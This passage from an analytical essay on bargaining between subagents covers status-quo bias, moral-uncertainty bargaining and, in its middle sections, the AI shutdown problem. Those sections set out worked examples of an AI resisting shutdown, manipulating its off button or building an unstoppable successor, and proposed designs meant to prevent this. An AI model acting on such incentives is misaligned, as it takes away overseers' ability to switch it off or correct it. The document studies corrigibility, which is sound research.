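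The 2011 paper extends the model to more players and finds that requiring more of them to agree creates two problems. More players might object, as in any vote, and each also becomes more biased because the status quo is harder to change. Under simple majority rule the bias disappears, because one pivotal player can always get the policy changed back. Similarly, a subagent in sole charge of Marta's hours would have no reason to fear a temporary change. Making it easier to move in one direction can backfire, since the player who prefers the opposite policy then guards that policy more closely.

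Dziuda and Loeper recommend fixing the fallback in advance. A sunset clause does this by giving a law an expiry date. Some governments also tie benefits to inflation, so payments adjust without a new vote. Marta could decide that her hours go back to part-time on the first of every month, if she can stick to that.

### Precedents that keep demands moderate

A status quo that follows past agreements doesn't always do harm. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, studies two players who bargain over a new unit each period. Each player either stays flexible or pays a small cost to commit to a demand for at least half. If only one commits, that player gets its demand and the other gets the rest. If both commit to demands that add up to more than one unit, they destroy that period's unit. If both stay flexible, they repeat their last successful division.

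For comparison, Pei first lets the status quo change in ways that the players can't influence. In every equilibrium where the players' choices depend only on the current status quo, a player that commits demands the whole unit. Asking for less would get it less from a flexible opponent and wouldn't help against one that has also demanded everything. The two players' average utilities in these equilibria add up to at most 1. With square-root utility, an even split in every period would give them a total of 1.41.

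Pei proves that when past divisions set the status quo, there are equilibria in which both players demand exactly half in almost every period, as the players become very patient and lose very little by committing. This holds even though a successful grab benefits a player for a long time, which might be expected to make players greedier.

The equations in his proof give each player's behaviour once the status quo is an even split. With square-root utility, a commitment cost of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99 (each period counts 1 per cent less than the one before), each player demands half about 97.6 per cent of the time, stays flexible 2.4 per cent of the time, and demands everything about once in 6,900 periods. A player that demands everything wins a great deal if its opponent is flexible, but the opponent nearly always demands half, and the player then gets nothing that period. The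 small chance of a lasting win exactly offsets this likely loss.

The theorem shows that moderate equilibria exist, but it doesn't show that players will find one, and Pei notes that the same game can have wasteful equilibria when the division is lopsided. His players also can't veto each other's choices. They are more like Schelling's smoker, whose craving can take over an evening without anyone's consent, than like Marta's subagents choosing a home. For such a person, the model adds the idea that a precedent can work as a deterrent. In Dziuda and Loeper's model, by contrast, each player can block any change, so the value of the future fallback gives each one another reason to refuse.

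### Moral theories at the table

Philosophers of moral uncertainty have argued in detail about whether an agent should bargain over its decisions separately or together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's 2019 draft models a person's moral theories as bargainers. The utility of an option to a theory is the option's choiceworthiness, or how strongly the theory favours it. The person's confidence in each theory is that theory's exponent in the Nash formula.

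One of their candidate fallbacks is the random dictator, a lottery that decides which theory's favourite option is taken. They show that when two theories disagree about two options, bargaining can't always improve on this lottery. If the fallback instead gives each theory the worse of its two results, Nash's rule produces the same lottery. Someone with 75 per cent confidence in one theory and 25 per cent in the other would take the first theory's option with 75 per cent probability. The result can change when a good compromise is added. If the favourites are worth (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the two theories and a third option is worth (0.7, 0.7), Nash's rule picks the third option for any confidence in the first theory between about 30 and 70 per cent.

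Compromises of this sort often appear only when a person looks at several decisions together. In the draft's main example, Jenny can either kill one person or let two die, and she can give a million dollars either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to homeless people nearby. She is equally confident in two theories. The utilitarian one slightly favours killing one over letting two die, and strongly favours the money going to extinction risk. The common-sense one slightly favours the homeless, and is strongly against killing. The utilitarian utility comes first in each pair:

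| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Give to reducing extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Give to the homeless | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If the theories bargain over each decision separately, Jenny tosses one coin to decide whether to kill and another to decide where to give the money. Each of the four combinations then has a one in four chance, including killing someone and giving to the homeless, which is dreadful according to both theories. The expected value is 0 on both theories. If the theories bargain over both decisions together, each gives way on the issue it cares about less. Jenny then lets two die and gives to reducing extinction risk, which has a value of 9 on each theory.

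Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this dependence the problem of small worlds. Nobody could work out a bargain covering every choice Jenny will ever face, and they see no principled place to stop short of that. An agent that maximises a weighted sum with fixed weights avoids this problem when the issues are separable. With equal weights, letting two die adds 18 to Jenny's sum whatever she does with the money, and giving to extinction risk adds 18 whatever she does about the killing, so she would make the same choices one at a time as together.

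### How the verdict changed

The main alternative to bargaining is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which is the sum of an option's choiceworthiness under each theory, weighted by the person's confidence in that theory. This requires a common scale for the theories. One version rescales the theories so that they all have the same spread of values over the options. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness.

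Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's other reason, besides small worlds, was that Nash's rule supports compromise in the wrong way. Many donors who can't decide between fighting poverty and protecting animals want to split their money. Nash's rule can recommend splitting, but it ranks splitting equal to a suitably weighted coin toss that sends the whole sum to one cause. They doubt that people who like splitting would be just as happy to toss the coin.

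On the other hand, they found bargaining somewhat more resistant to fanaticism, in which a theory that a person hardly believes determines her decisions because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. Without bargaining, someone who is almost sure that insects can't suffer might spend her life helping them because there are so many. But this protection depends on the fallback. Suppose a theory with 99 per cent of her confidence values two options at 1 and 0, while a theory with 1 per cent values them at 0 and 1. If the fallback is worth −200 to the first theory and 0 to the second, Nash's rule picks the option that the second theory ranks higher, because a breakdown in bargaining would be far worse by the first theory's standards than conceding.

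In the abstract of their Global Priorities Institute working paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt still ranked the rival higher. By the time the article appeared in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024, they considered it an open question which of the two was better.

### Deciding how much to decide

Kaczmarek and colleagues defend bargaining with a different fallback, in which each theory controls a share of the person's resources, an idea Plant (2022) had explored in *Wheeling and dealing*. When there is nothing to divide, they suggest giving each theory lottery tickets in proportion to the person's confidence in it. This is close to the random dictator, but the theories can make contracts before the draw.

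In one of their cases, ten giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another. Blocking one shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the others, while blocking neither saves six giraffes and twelve canaries. A person is equally torn between a theory that values all these animals equally and one that counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. If the winner of the draw simply did what it liked, the theories would expect 15 and 7.5. Leaving both shafts alone is worth 18 and 9, so they agree in advance to do that whoever wins. (The paper's own table has 16 and 8, which doesn't match its number of survivors, but the theories would reach the same agreement.)

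Sometimes no contract is possible and the draw decides. If a person has 10 per cent confidence in a theory that requires him to push a man in front of a runaway trolley and 90 per cent in one that forbids it, the draw leaves a 10 per cent chance that he pushes. One of the paper's three authors finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. The paper also offers a variant in which the person skips the draw and takes the option most likely to win it.

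Their answer to the problem of small worlds, which they call decisionism, is that the theories should bargain over the plans the person can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on any of the four combinations, so her theories bargain over all four and she gets the compromise worth 9 to each. No human can settle on a complete plan for the rest of her life, so the theories never have to bargain over one. They also point out that the rescaled version of the rival has a small-worlds problem too. For example, if Jenny rescales the theories separately for each decision, they always disagree by equal amounts and cancel out, although scaling them over a fixed, wider set of options would avoid this.

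Decisionism gives a reason for drawing the line somewhere and the sensible result for Jenny. But it makes the right choice depend on how much a person can hold in mind, so a better planner with the same beliefs and values might have to act differently. It also doesn't settle what happens when the decisions come at different times. Suppose Jenny has to choose about the killing in January and about the money in December. In January, the utilitarian theory gives way and she lets two die. By December, the common-sense theory already has what it cared about most. If the theories bargain afresh over the money, she tosses a coin to decide whether it goes to reducing extinction risk or to the homeless, which gives the utilitarian theory an expected −0.5 and the common-sense theory 9.5. The utilitarian theory would have done better with two separate coin tosses, so if it expects a new bargain in December,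 it won't give way in January. Deciding on the whole plan in January helps Jenny only if she will still follow it in December.

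## An internal veto for shutting down an AI

Designers of an AI that people may want to switch off face a problem like Jenny's. What the AI does now can affect both whether someone later presses a shutdown button and how the AI responds. An AI with a single goal usually has a reason to resist, because it can't finish its task once it is off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) cites a leading statement of the problem by Elliott Thornley, which says that the AI should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause a press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. An agent that accepts shutdown without manipulating the button is corrigible, a term that Nate Soares and colleagues used more broadly in 2015. In 2024, John Wentworth and David Lorell proposed building such an agent from two subagents that each hold a veto.

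### A bet on the button

Suppose an AI packs parcels in a warehouse. It acts twice, and between the two actions its shutdown button is either pressed or not. The task subagent wants parcels packed, and the shutdown subagent wants the AI to switch off. Both subagents must agree on each action; otherwise, the AI takes a default action.

With ordinary beliefs, the subagents would fight over the button. Wentworth and Lorell avoid this by making each subagent plan as if the button were certain to be in the state it prefers, which is unpressed for the task subagent and pressed for the shutdown subagent. Each also plans as if nothing the AI or anyone else does can affect the button. In causal-model notation, the task subagent maximises its expected utility given do(button = unpressed). The "do" means that something outside the model sets the button, while everything that would normally cause a press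 stays as it was.

Wentworth and Lorell expect the subagents to bet all their influence on the button. The task subagent thinks the button will never be pressed, so it promises to obey the shutdown subagent if it is. The shutdown subagent thinks the button will be pressed, so it promises to obey the task subagent if it isn't. Critch's likelihood rule gives the same result, since a subagent that put the chance of a press at zero loses all its weight if the button is pressed. The first action must also be at least as good as the default for both subagents. The task subagent might like to build a second AI that packs parcels for ever and has no button, but the shutdown subagent would veto it.

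They are less sure of their third claim, that neither subagent will want to manipulate the button. A reader challenged it with three equally likely situations. Someone presses the button in the first and nobody does in the second, and both subagents get 0 in each. In the third, the AI controls the button. The task subagent then gets 6 and the shutdown subagent gets −6, whether or not the AI presses it.

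Suppose each subagent averages only over the situations in which the button does what that subagent assumes. If the AI presses the button in the third situation, the task subagent expects 0 and the shutdown subagent expects −3, the average of 0 and −6. If the AI leaves it up, the task subagent expects 3 and the shutdown subagent expects 0. Both prefer the second plan, so they agree to control the button.

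The do() device prevents this by having each subagent average over all three situations with the button set from outside, so the AI's choice in the third makes no difference. The reader accepted this but added that the AI would have no reason to let people reach the button. Wentworth and Lorell had already conceded that their design doesn't make the AI keep the button working or protect the people who might press it.

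### What the shutdown subagent can gain

Doing nothing is the obvious default action because it is usually harmless. But the shutdown subagent may value an idle AI as much as a switched-off one. If so, it gains nothing by agreeing to any other action, and the warehouse AI never packs any parcels. Wentworth and Lorell raise this problem themselves. The AI will work only if the shutdown subagent can do better than the default.

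A reader suggested adding an action that does nothing except give the shutdown subagent one extra unit of utility. The task subagent would promise to take this action after a button press, since it doesn't expect the button to be pressed. The shutdown subagent could then accept a first action that lowered its utility by up to 1. Suppose ordinary packing lowers its utility by 0.2, because a busy machine is harder to stop, and creating an unstoppable successor lowers it by 5. With a bonus of 1, the shutdown subagent would accept the packing but veto the successor, while with a bonus of 6 it would accept both. The designer would therefore need to know roughly how much each action lowers the shutdown subagent's utility.

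Thornley objected that the veto might block long-term investments. In his example, doing nothing yields 0, 0, 0 over three steps, and investing yields −1, 10, 10. A subagent that is sure the AI will be shut down at the second step compares −1 with 0 and refuses. The reply was that these numbers measure success at the task, but the shutdown subagent has a different utility function. If the −1 is money spent on a packing machine, a subagent that only wants a clean shutdown needn't object. It would object if a half-installed machine made the AI harder to switch off, and the AI could then invest only if the rest of the deal made up for that added difficulty.

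Thornley also worried that subagents with such mistaken beliefs about the button might be hard to build, and that the mistake could distort their other beliefs, a drawback acknowledged in the reply. Another reader pointed out that the agent would bet as if a person reaching for the button had no bearing on whether the button would be pressed, and could lose money to anyone who knew better. Adding a third subagent, which has ordinary beliefs and cares only about winning bets inside the agent, might fix this. Nobody in the discussion could say whether it would also bring back the motive to influence the button.

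### Too many vetoes, or too much power in each

An AI that runs for a long time needs one subagent for each moment when someone might first press the shutdown button, plus one for the case where nobody does. Wentworth and Lorell suggest the same approach for other instructions, with a subagent for every possible sequence of instructions. Ten yes-or-no instructions would require 1,024 subagents.

One commenter argued that with so many subagents holding vetoes, at least one would almost certainly refuse, though he thought the design might still solve the shutdown problem itself. Another replied that as the possible times for a button press get closer together, the subagents for neighbouring times become more alike, so their number matters less. The first commenter could accept this for the timing of a press, but not for requests as different as baking a chocolate cake and running a pottery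 company.

Wentworth and Lorell want the task subagent to have most of the bargaining power, so that the AI mostly does its job. A commenter objected that any subagent with a real veto can demand an equal share and threaten to block everything if it doesn't get one. Whether the threat is worth making depends on how that subagent expects the others to respond. A designer could make some vetoes fail at random, but that would also weaken the protection against an unstoppable successor. Nash's rule with unequal exponents describes a division that favors one side, but it doesn't give a way to make a veto holder settle for less.

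### Nash's rule without the do() device

Wentworth and Lorell don't specify how the subagents reach agreement. In *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem*, A.H. (2024) tries a version of Nash bargaining in which both subagents have ordinary beliefs about the button. The task subagent's utility depends only on the AI's two actions. The shutdown subagent's utility is high if the AI shuts down after the button is pressed and 0 if the AI ignores the press. A.H. doesn't specify its value if nobody presses the button. Both utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the AI maximises the expected value of their product.

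Ignoring a press makes the product 0, so this AI obeys if shutting down still gives the task subagent a value above 0. But it has a reason to influence beforehand whether the button is pressed. Suppose the task subagent values finishing the task at 0.9 and stopping early at 0.5, and the shutdown subagent values an obeyed press at 1 and no press at 0.5. The product is then 0.5 with a press and 0.45 without one, so the AI would rather have its button pressed.

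It will even pay for this. Let p be the chance of a press, and let v₁ and v₀ be the products with and without one. Suppose some action raises the chance by δ but lowers v₁ by ε and v₀ by Δ. The AI gains from this action if

δ(v₁ − v₀ + Δ − ε) > pε + (1 − p)Δ.

This is A.H.'s condition, slightly rearranged, and multiplying out the two expected values confirms it. If giving up 0.01 of task utility raises the chance of a press from 10 to 90 per cent, the left side is 0.036 and the right side is 0.0055, so the AI makes the trade. If the shutdown subagent's utility without a press is 0.6 instead of 0.5, the product without a press rises to 0.54, and the AI would give up task utility to prevent a press. It is indifferent only if that subagent's utility without a press is about 0.56.

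However, A.H.'s formula isn't Nash's rule, which maximises the product of the expected utilities. The two rules come apart when obeying costs the task subagent everything. One subagent then gets 0 whether the AI obeys or not, so A.H.'s product is 0 either way and the AI has no reason to prefer obeying. To apply Nash's rule, assume the following:

- The subagents bargain after someone has pressed the button.
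- Ignoring the press is worth 1 to the task subagent and 0 to the shutdown subagent, and obeying is worth 0 and 1.
- Failing to agree is worth (0, 0).
- The subagents have equal bargaining power, and the AI can choose by lottery and stick to the result.

If the AI obeys with probability q, the task subagent expects 1 − q and the shutdown subagent expects q. The product is

q(1 − q) = 1/4 − (q − 1/2)²,

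which is largest when q is one half. The AI therefore obeys half the time, which makes for a poor off switch.

The probability that the AI obeys depends on the fallback. If failing to agree is worth d to the shutdown subagent, the product becomes (1 − q)(q − d), and the AI obeys with probability (1 + d)/2. An idle AI might be worth 0.8 to the shutdown subagent after someone presses the shutdown button, which would raise the probability to 90 per cent. But the more the shutdown subagent likes the fallback, the more likely it is to refuse ordinary work before the button is pressed.

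The result also changes if the subagents bargain beforehand over the whole policy. Suppose they agree that the chance of a press is p. If nobody presses, the task subagent gets 1 and the shutdown subagent gets c, the value that A.H. leaves open. The task subagent then expects 1 − pq, and the shutdown subagent expects (1 − p)c + pq. Setting the derivative of their product to zero gives

q = [1 − (1 − p)c] / (2p),

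and the AI always obeys if this comes to more than 1. The table shows how often it obeys a press under such an agreement:

| Value to the shutdown subagent if nobody presses | 10% chance of a press | 50% chance of a press | Certain press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 55% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

So if the shutdown subagent is fully satisfied when nobody presses the button, the AI obeys a press half the time, however likely a press is. A less satisfied shutdown subagent can secure more obedience by bargaining in advance, but only if the agreement is binding. If the subagents bargained again after the press, the AI would go back to obeying half the time.

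Even a binding agreement leaves the AI with a reason to manipulate the button. If no press is worth 0 to the shutdown subagent and the chance of a press is 10 per cent, the largest product is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and raising the chance to 50 per cent would increase it to 0.25. If no press is worth 1, the largest product is (1 − p/2)², where p is the chance of a press, so the AI gains by making a press less likely. Correcting the formula changes how often the AI obeys, but A.H. is still right that the AI isn't corrigible. A.H. suspects that the problem comes from turning the two subagents into a single utility maximiser. Maximising the expected product does that, but Nash's rule doesn't, and it has the same problem.

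Wentworth replied to A.H. that the do() device was the main thing missing. With it, the task subagent expects 1 whatever the AI promises to do after a press, and the shutdown subagent expects q. Their product is q, which is largest when the AI always obeys. The product doesn't depend on the real chance of a press, so the AI gains nothing by changing that chance. Any other rule that picked a Pareto optimal deal would also make q equal to 1, so the obedience comes from the subagents' assumptions about the button, not from Nash's rule. The drawback is that the task subagent must keep planning for an unpressed button even after the AI has seen it pressed.

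### Gaps in preference instead of vetoes

Thornley's own proposal, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), is to train an AI to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST), without using subagents that bargain. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. A POST-agent in the warehouse may prefer packing more parcels in a ten-step life, but it has no preference between a ten-step and a twenty-step life, however many parcels it packs in each.

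These preferences are incomplete, like the pizza committee's, but a POST-agent chooses at random between options it can't rank, whereas the committee keeps the pizza it has. One reason Thornley gives for not relying on the status quo is that some sets of options don't contain an obvious one. An earlier version of his idea, which he entered in the AI Alignment Awards contest, prompted Wentworth and Lorell to argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that subagents would make contracts that remove gaps in the agent's preferences.

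An agent that chose at random whether to resist shutdown would be dangerous. According to Thornley, competent agents outside training won't face a simple choice between resisting and not resisting, because every action leaves some chance of every possible length of time before shutdown. Resisting only makes a longer time more likely. He compares the agent to a customer who gets a free ice cream, with a wheel deciding the flavour. If she has no preference between the flavours, she won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. Similarly, a POST-agent won't give anything up to shift probability from one length to another.

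In one of his examples, an agent cares only about paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip and then has a 90 per cent chance of being shut down. If it happens to stay on, it makes two more. If it resists, it doesn't make the first paperclip, but its chance of early shutdown falls to 10 per cent. It expects 1.2 paperclips if it allows shutdown and 1.8 if it resists, so an ordinary maximiser resists. A POST-agent compares the two actions separately for each length of life. Allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip instead of 0 in a short life and 3 instead of 2 in a long one, so it allows shutdown.

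The argument holds only if resisting shutdown takes resources away from the agent's task. Thornley thinks it nearly always does, because resisting uses time or computing power. An agent might still block shutdown by accident, for example by building a paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button, so he recommends several independent ways to switch the agent off.

POST-agents can also invest. Thornley derives a stronger rule under which the agent adds up an action's expected utility at each possible length of its life, ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose one action earns 1 dollar now and nothing later, and another earns nothing now and 3 dollars later. The first is worth 1 in a short life and 1 in a long one, for a total of 2. The second is worth 0 and 3, for a total of 3, so the agent chooses it. If each length had a subagent with a veto, and the first action was the default,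 the short-life subagent would veto the second. Thornley's rule is closer to Harsanyi's weighted sum, because a gain at one length can outweigh a loss at another, and the agent can't change the weights by making a longer life more likely. The agent also doesn't need false beliefs, since it can follow the rule while knowing that it could delay shutdown.

This indifference can make the agent reckless. Suppose honest work earns 1 dollar and carries a 1 per cent chance of early shutdown, stealing earns 2 dollars and carries a 99 per cent chance of early shutdown, and an agent that stays on earns another 100 dollars. Working earns 100 dollars on average and stealing earns 3. But stealing earns a dollar more whether or not the agent is shut down early, so the agent steals. Thornley answers that people can then switch it off and retrain it to dislike stealing.

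A POST-agent can have a reason to manipulate shutdown in advance, as subagents without the do() device did in the reader's example. In Thornley's version, the agent will toss a coin and earn 3 extra dollars on tails if it isn't shut down early. It could build a robot beforehand that would resist shutdown only on tails. More of the long lives would then be ones where the coin lands tails, which raises their average from 2.50 to 3.33 dollars, while short lives stay at 2 dollars. The agent would build the robot if it were free, but not if it cost more than about 42 cents, because it would have to pay whether its life was long or short. Thornley expects such schemes to be costly in practice and the cheapest of them to be easy to notice.

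In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) train agents with a reward that falls if they keep choosing trajectories of the same length. The agents can't see or remember which lengths they chose before, so they have to vary them at random. Thorstad describes one of the small grid games used for this, in which agents collect coins and can press a button that postpones shutdown. The trained agents scored close to the maximum both for choosing evenly between the lengths and for collecting coins within each length.

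Thorstad objects that an agent trained to choose evenly between a short and a long game will do so however much more it could achieve in the long one. If the short game offered 1 coin and the long one 100, it would average 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent would get 100. In Thornley's account, a deployed agent no longer chooses at random, but it still won't use resources to avoid an early shutdown that nobody wants. Thorstad calls such losses a safety tax. Whether the tax is justified depends on how strongly AI systems would otherwise resist shutdown, and he argues that the existing evidence doesn't show they would resist in the most important cases, when continuing to run would lead to catastrophe.

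## Whether people and AI systems behave this way

Many people keep what they already have, much as a unanimity committee would. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) tested this in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* with a questionnaire that 486 students filled in during economics classes, with no money depending on their answers. One question asked how to invest an inheritance. In the neutral version, the student had inherited cash and could choose freely among several investments. In the other versions, a large part of the inheritance was already in one of those investments, and switching cost almost nothing. Each student saw only one version of each question, so the results compare different groups of students.

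### Staying in either job

The effect was especially large in a question about an academic choosing between a job on the East Coast and one on the West Coast. When neither was the current job, 74 per cent of students chose the East. When the academic already worked in the East, 80 per cent chose to stay there, and when the academic already worked in the West, 79 per cent chose to stay. If the groups had similar tastes, at least 59 per cent of students (80 + 79 − 100) would have refused to swap in either direction, like the pizza committee. The groups had only 20 to 38 members, so this figure is rough.

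Over all the choices in the main questions, Samuelson and Zeckhauser fitted two equations:

- share choosing an option when it is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × its share in the neutral version
- share choosing it when something else is the status quo = 0.83 × its share in the neutral version

These are the shares we would see if 17 per cent of people kept whatever they had and everyone else chose as they would have without a status quo. If one of two equally popular options became the status quo, it would get 59 per cent and the other would get 41 per cent.

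In *Revisiting status quo bias*, Xiao, Lam and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the questions in two preregistered experiments with 311 and 316 Americans. They found the bias again for jobs, investments and budgets, but no substantial support for it in choices of car colour. The original study also found hardly any bias when people chose between a silver and a red car, though it found more with four colours. A committee of subagents could behave this way because two jobs can differ in ways that matter to several of a person's aims, so switching from either job to the other may give some subagent a reason to object, while few subagents care about the colour of a car.

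In another question, some students imagined running a firm in an older building and stated how much more rent they would pay for a newer, better-located one. Others started in the newer building and stated how large a rent cut would get them to move to the older one. In both cases the new landlord would cover the cost of moving. The average increase was about 10 per cent of the newer building's rent, and the average cut was about 22 per cent of it. At a rent difference of 15 per cent, a student with these average limits would stay in whichever building they started in, just as Bewley's ticket buyer neither buys nor sells at prices between 0.40 and 0.60.

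The same pattern appears outside the classroom. Harvard employees could choose among several health plans. In 1986, 10 per cent of those enrolling for the first time picked the old Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan, while 31 per cent of all other employees were still in it. Older employees liked that plan better, but the gap remained when Samuelson and Zeckhauser compared people of similar ages. In most years, fewer than 4 per cent of employees switched plans.

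### What would get Marta to move?

Behaviour like this has several possible explanations, and each predicts that something different would get Marta out of her town:

| Explanation | Why she stays | What would get her to move |
|---|---|---|
| Switching costs | Any move is a lot of trouble | Someone else taking care of the move |
| Inattention | She hasn't thought about moving | Someone asking her to choose |
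| Loss aversion | Losses count for more than gains of the same size | A large enough gain of any kind |
| Bargaining subagents | One subagent would lose by the move | Something that makes up for that subagent's loss |

Samuelson and Zeckhauser ruled out switching costs in their questionnaire, either by saying that there were none or by choosing cases where none would arise. Inattention can't explain much there either, because they asked students to make a choice in every question. But inattention could explain a lot about pensions. University staff in one large American scheme could change how they divided their contributions between bonds and shares every year for free, but only 28 per cent of those surveyed had ever done so. One in four described their original division as a guess, which is hard to see as a bargain that some subagent is now defending.

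Loss aversion is the most serious alternative to the subagent explanation. *The endowment effect, loss aversion, and status quo bias* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) describes an economist who bought wine for about $10 a bottle and now will neither sell a bottle at its auction price of $200 nor buy another at that price. If giving up a bottle hurts him more than getting one pleases him, that would explain both refusals without subagents. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found status quo bias even in questions that did not present the options as gains and losses, so they regard loss aversion as only part of the explanation.

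The two accounts differ over what can compensate for a loss. Suppose Marta is a single loss-averse agent who measures career and family on one scale and counts losses double. Moving to the capital would bring a career gain of 6 and a family loss of 4, for a total of 6 − 2 × 4 = −2, so she stays. If a better job raised the career gain to 9, the total would be +1 and she would go. If she were instead a committee of subagents, she would still stay, because the better job does nothing for the family subagent, though a carer for her parents could change its vote. To tell the accounts apart, we would have to offer her benefits to one aim that she can't use to help the other, and see whether she moves only when the benefits go to the aim that would otherwise lose.

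The Harvard data contain something close to such an offer. When a new version of the Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan came out, 466 employees moved to it from the standard plan, about 5 per cent of everyone enrolled. The new plan kept the free choice of doctor and had lower premiums but a higher deductible. The moves are evidence against a large fixed cost of switching, because people who wouldn't move to a different kind of plan did move to a similar one. They would also fit a subagent that vetoes any plan that might mean losing the family doctor. But the similar plan was also easier to evaluate, and Samuelson and Zeckhauser suggest that this was part of the reason people switched.

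Bargaining also predicts that a better fallback for one aim changes the compromise. On the quarter circle, Marta's choice under Nash's rule moved towards the capital when staying became worth 6 to her career subagent instead of 0. A loss-averse agent that simply added up her gains would choose the middle of the arc both times, since that point involves no loss on either aim. But if each extra unit of gain matters less than the one before, a single agent's choice can shift too. Nash's rule is equivalent to maximising the sum of the logarithms of the gains, so a single agent that maximised this sum would choose exactly as the two bargainers do, and Marta's choices alone could not show which of the two models describes her.

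One result from the questionnaire is evidence against vetoes. Students played a water commissioner dividing scarce water between a town and its farmers, after reading how much the previous commissioner had given the town in an earlier drought. When that amount was 100,000, 200,000 or 300,000 acre-feet, students gave the town an average of 153,000, 183,000 or 200,000. If a student had one subagent for the town and one for the farmers, and both always wanted more water, each would have vetoed any change that favoured the other, and the allocation would have stayed the same. But only 21 per cent of students kept the lowest amount and 6 per cent kept the highest. Samuelson and Zeckhauser attribute the results to anchoring, in which people start from a number they have seen and adjust it too little. The test is imperfect because an allocation from an earlier drought is more like a precedent than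 a fallback.

### Why evolution might keep the conflict

Livnat and Pippenger (2006), in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, found mathematically that under natural physiological limits, the best possible decision-making system can contain selfish agents that conflict with one another, even though the system as a whole has a single purpose. Natural selection could therefore produce a brain whose parts work against each other, even if selection acts only on the whole animal.

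A contest between parts of an agent can serve a single purpose. An imaginary animal should eat if its hunger is greater than the danger nearby, both rated from 0 to 10, and hide if the danger is greater. No part of its brain can take in both signals. One part senses hunger and always pushes for eating, and the other senses danger and always pushes for hiding. Each pushes as hard as its own signal is strong, and the stronger push wins. With hunger at 6 and danger at 4, the animal eats. If the danger rises to 8, it hides. The contest always produces the right choice, even though either part on its own would soon kill the animal.

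Livnat and Pippenger's result gives Wentworth some support, since it removes one reason for doubting that a brain shaped by evolution could contain subagents. It doesn't show that real brains contain them, and conflict between subagents doesn't imply that each can veto the others. The parts of the invented animal regularly overrule each other. If the animal could hide only when the part that senses hunger agreed, predators could easily catch it.

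### Language models that advise doing nothing

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, also seem to favour inaction in some situations, a preference psychologists call omission bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, asked a range of models to decide or advise on realistic moral dilemmas. According to the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, their first study compared the models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the greater good. When the best overall result conflicted with a moral rule, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more strongly than the people did.

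A preregistered second study with 490 people found the same bias. It also found that most of the models, though not GPT-4o, tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. Suppose a model answers yes to "Should I act?" 20 per cent of the time and yes to "Should I hold back?" 60 per cent of the time. It endorses acting in 20 per cent of cases under the first wording and 40 per cent under the second. On average it still favours inaction 70 per cent of the time, but the first wording makes it look more reluctant to act than that. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that both biases also appeared in more natural, everyday dilemmas, where the human participants showed neither.

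A committee that votes on outcomes would not change its vote because of the wording. Omission bias is also closer to a default action than to a preference for the status quo, since doing nothing in a case like the mining disaster lets things get worse. And a single training objective that rewarded caution could produce the same advice without any subagents failing to agree.

Results of this kind need checking. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that earlier comparisons between models and people had mixed up moral preferences with reactions to how the options appeared on the page. Changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change the models' answers. They concluded that the earlier findings could not be upheld. Cheung and colleagues found the tendency to say no by varying the wording of their questions,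 so their evidence for omission bias is stronger than it would have been with a single wording.

### Do the gaps close as models grow?

A unanimity committee leaves some options unranked. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models do too by asking which of two outcomes they preferred. Larger models were indifferent less often. Mazeika and colleagues read this as a sign that preferences become more complete as models grow, but warned that greater decisiveness alone could reflect preferences arranged at random.

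They also looked for cycles among three outcomes. If a model decided each of the three pairs by tossing a coin, two of the eight equally likely patterns, or 25 per cent, would be cycles. In the largest models, cycles appeared less than 1 per cent of the time, so these models were clearly not choosing at random. But a committee that needs unanimity doesn't produce cycles either, so the absence of cycles doesn't show that a model has a single utility function.

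The most relevant test was whether a utility function could predict the choices. Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, which treats the value of each option as varying at random around an average. The chance of choosing A over B is then

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where μ is an option's average value, σ is how much the value varies, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If the averages are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. The larger the language model, the more accurately this formula predicted its preferences.

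An agent with gaps like the pizza committee's would not fit the formula if it chose at random between options it couldn't rank. It would be as likely to choose mushroom as pepperoni plus a penny, so those two would need the same average value. But it would reliably choose pepperoni plus a penny over pepperoni alone, so mushroom would need a higher average than pepperoni. By the same reasoning with the pizzas swapped, pepperoni would need a higher average than mushroom, which is a contradiction. The good fit in large models is therefore some evidence that they have few gaps of this kind among the outcomes in the test.

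Asking a model to choose between two outcomes on paper doesn't test for inertia, because the model starts with neither. The agent that Masatlioglu and Ok describe can choose by adding up its criteria when it owns nothing, so a utility function would fit its choices in such a test perfectly. Yet it would refuse many trades once it owned something. A test for inertia would have to give the model one of the two options first, as Samuelson and Zeckhauser did with their students, then repeat the choice starting from the other option, and try a small bonus for switching in each direction.

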